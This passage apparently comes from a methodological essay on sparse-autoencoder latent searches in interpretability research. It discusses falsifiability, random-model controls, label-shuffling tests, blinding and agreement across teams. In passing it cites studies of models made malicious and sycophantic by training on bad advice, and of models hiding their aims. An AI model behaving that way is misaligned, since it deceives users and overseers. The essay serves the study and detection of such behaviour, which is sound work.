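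Expectations do less damage if they determine only what the researcher asks. Leavitt and Morcos (2020) warned in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* that interpretability researchers relied too heavily on intuition and had drawn misleading conclusions as a result. They proposed using intuition as a starting point for clear hypotheses that an experiment could prove wrong.

*Position* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar distinction for SAEs. SAEs did badly on tests that took a concept as input, such as finding texts about dogs or making the model more sycophantic, and well on tests that produced a concept as output, such as finding what makes people click on a headline. The output concept doesn't have to be new to anyone. A researcher may be familiar with surprise and still not know that it predicts clicks.

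The main example of discovery starts with a collection of texts and a number attached to each, such as how many people clicked on a headline. The researcher trains an SAE on representations of the texts, selects the latents that best predict the number, and has a language model label them. Each label becomes a hypothesis. This method produced more hypotheses that held up statistically than methods that used topic models, word counts or a language model alone, and people rated its hypotheses as more helpful. A related study applied SAEs to human preference data, which is used to train chatbots, and found that raters often favoured toxic replies.

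The method also has a safeguard that monitoring lacks, because once the researcher has put a concept into words, they can label the texts for it directly and test the hypothesis without the latent. A latent that misses half of the surprising headlines can still lead to the right idea, even though it would be a bad detector.

The search in GPT-4o fits this description well. Wang and colleagues chose to ask why training on bad advice makes a model malicious, but sarcasm was not part of that question. The "provocative" latent behind both misalignment and sycophancy was just as unexpected. They say that SAEs led them to testable hypotheses faster than simpler methods would have.

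Peng and colleagues' distinction is less clear-cut in safety work than it is for headlines. A headline's click count doesn't depend on what the researcher thinks, but a misalignment score depends on a rubric that somebody wrote. Human labels are also a weaker safeguard. People can agree on whether a headline is surprising, but they can't label a reply for whether the model was hiding its aims, at least not from the text alone, so the researcher has to test that hypothesis by intervening on the model. Peng and colleagues also accept that someone might consider acting on known concepts the more important problem, and they note increasingly positive results for SAEs there, especially after accounting for cost.

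The timing of the researcher's judgment also matters. OpenAI's team selected its ten latents by steering and interpreted them only afterward, while the teams that searched open models chose theirs partly by label, so their expectations influenced the selection.

### Testing the search itself

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis reported brain activity related to the people's emotions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that researchers should test interpretability methods the same way, by running the whole analysis on a system known to lack what they are looking for. Its example uses a language model with random weights and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some of the model's activations correlated with whether the review was positive, and a simple probe predicted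 this better than chance. Other researchers have found interpretable-looking SAE latents in random networks.

Correcting for the number of comparisons removes the weakest of these false findings, but others remain because a random network still carries information about which words are in the text. The paper therefore recommends comparing each result with what the same method finds in a randomised model. For latents, this would require training a new dictionary on the randomised model.

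A working model that lacks the behaviour would often be a more informative control. Steering alone can't distinguish a model with the behaviour from one without it, because OpenAI's screen steered the original GPT-4o, which was not misaligned. In the GPT-4o search, one could rank latents by how much their activation increases in a copy trained on *good* advice, then steer with the top 1,000 as before. If this ranking supplied nearly as many effective latents, the original ranking would have contributed little. This is a real possibility, because most of the latents chosen in Llama also became more active after training on good medical advice.

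Shuffling the prompt labels takes even less work. The researcher randomly reassigns which prompts count as positive, repeats the ranking, and records the highest score that any latent achieves. After $B$ shuffles, the probability of getting a top score this high by chance is about

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles whose top score is at least the real one}}{B + 1}$$

If 12 of 999 shuffles match or beat the real top score, $p$ is 0.013. This already accounts for the number of latents, because each shuffle takes the maximum over the whole dictionary. With matched pairs, the researcher swaps the labels within pairs, so five pairs allow only 32 arrangements, and even a perfect latent can't get a $p$ below about 0.03. Searches based on a handful of prompts can therefore barely pass this test. The test also doesn't protect against surface cues, since a latent that detects a word more common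 in the positive prompts can still pass, however many shuffles the researcher runs.

The names given to latents need a separate check. Researchers could use blinding, as medical trials do, though this is not an established practice in the field. They could mix the 20 top-ranked latents with 20 low-ranked ones that are active about equally often, and give the texts that activate each latent to people who know neither the ranking nor the behaviour being studied. After these people have named all 40, someone else who doesn't know the ranking would mark the names that seem relevant to the behaviour. If 15 of the top latents and 3 of the others get a mark, that would suggest the ranking picks out relevant latents. If the counts are 9 and 8, readers could have found a plausible story in almost any list.

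Agreement between methods is useful if the methods don't share their assumptions. Two random lists of 100 latents from a dictionary of 2.1 million would share a latent about once in 200 attempts, but if both lists were drawn at random from the same 1,000 candidates, they would share about ten. Two rankings that use the same prompts can also agree because of something odd in the prompts.

It would be better still to give several teams the same model and dictionary and let each design its own search. When neuroscientists tried this with one set of brain scans and one research question, the groups reached different results. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also points to psychology, where researchers responded to a run of false findings by publishing their hypotheses and methods in advance. In a latent search, the team would fix the prompts, score, cut-off and rubric, and write down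 which kinds of latent it expects to find, before computing any ranking.

Two teams could find different latents for the same behaviour without either making a mistake, because a large model may have several separate mechanisms that can each produce it. Ablating each team's latents separately and then together would help distinguish this case from a mistake, because the behaviour might survive either ablation alone but not the two combined.
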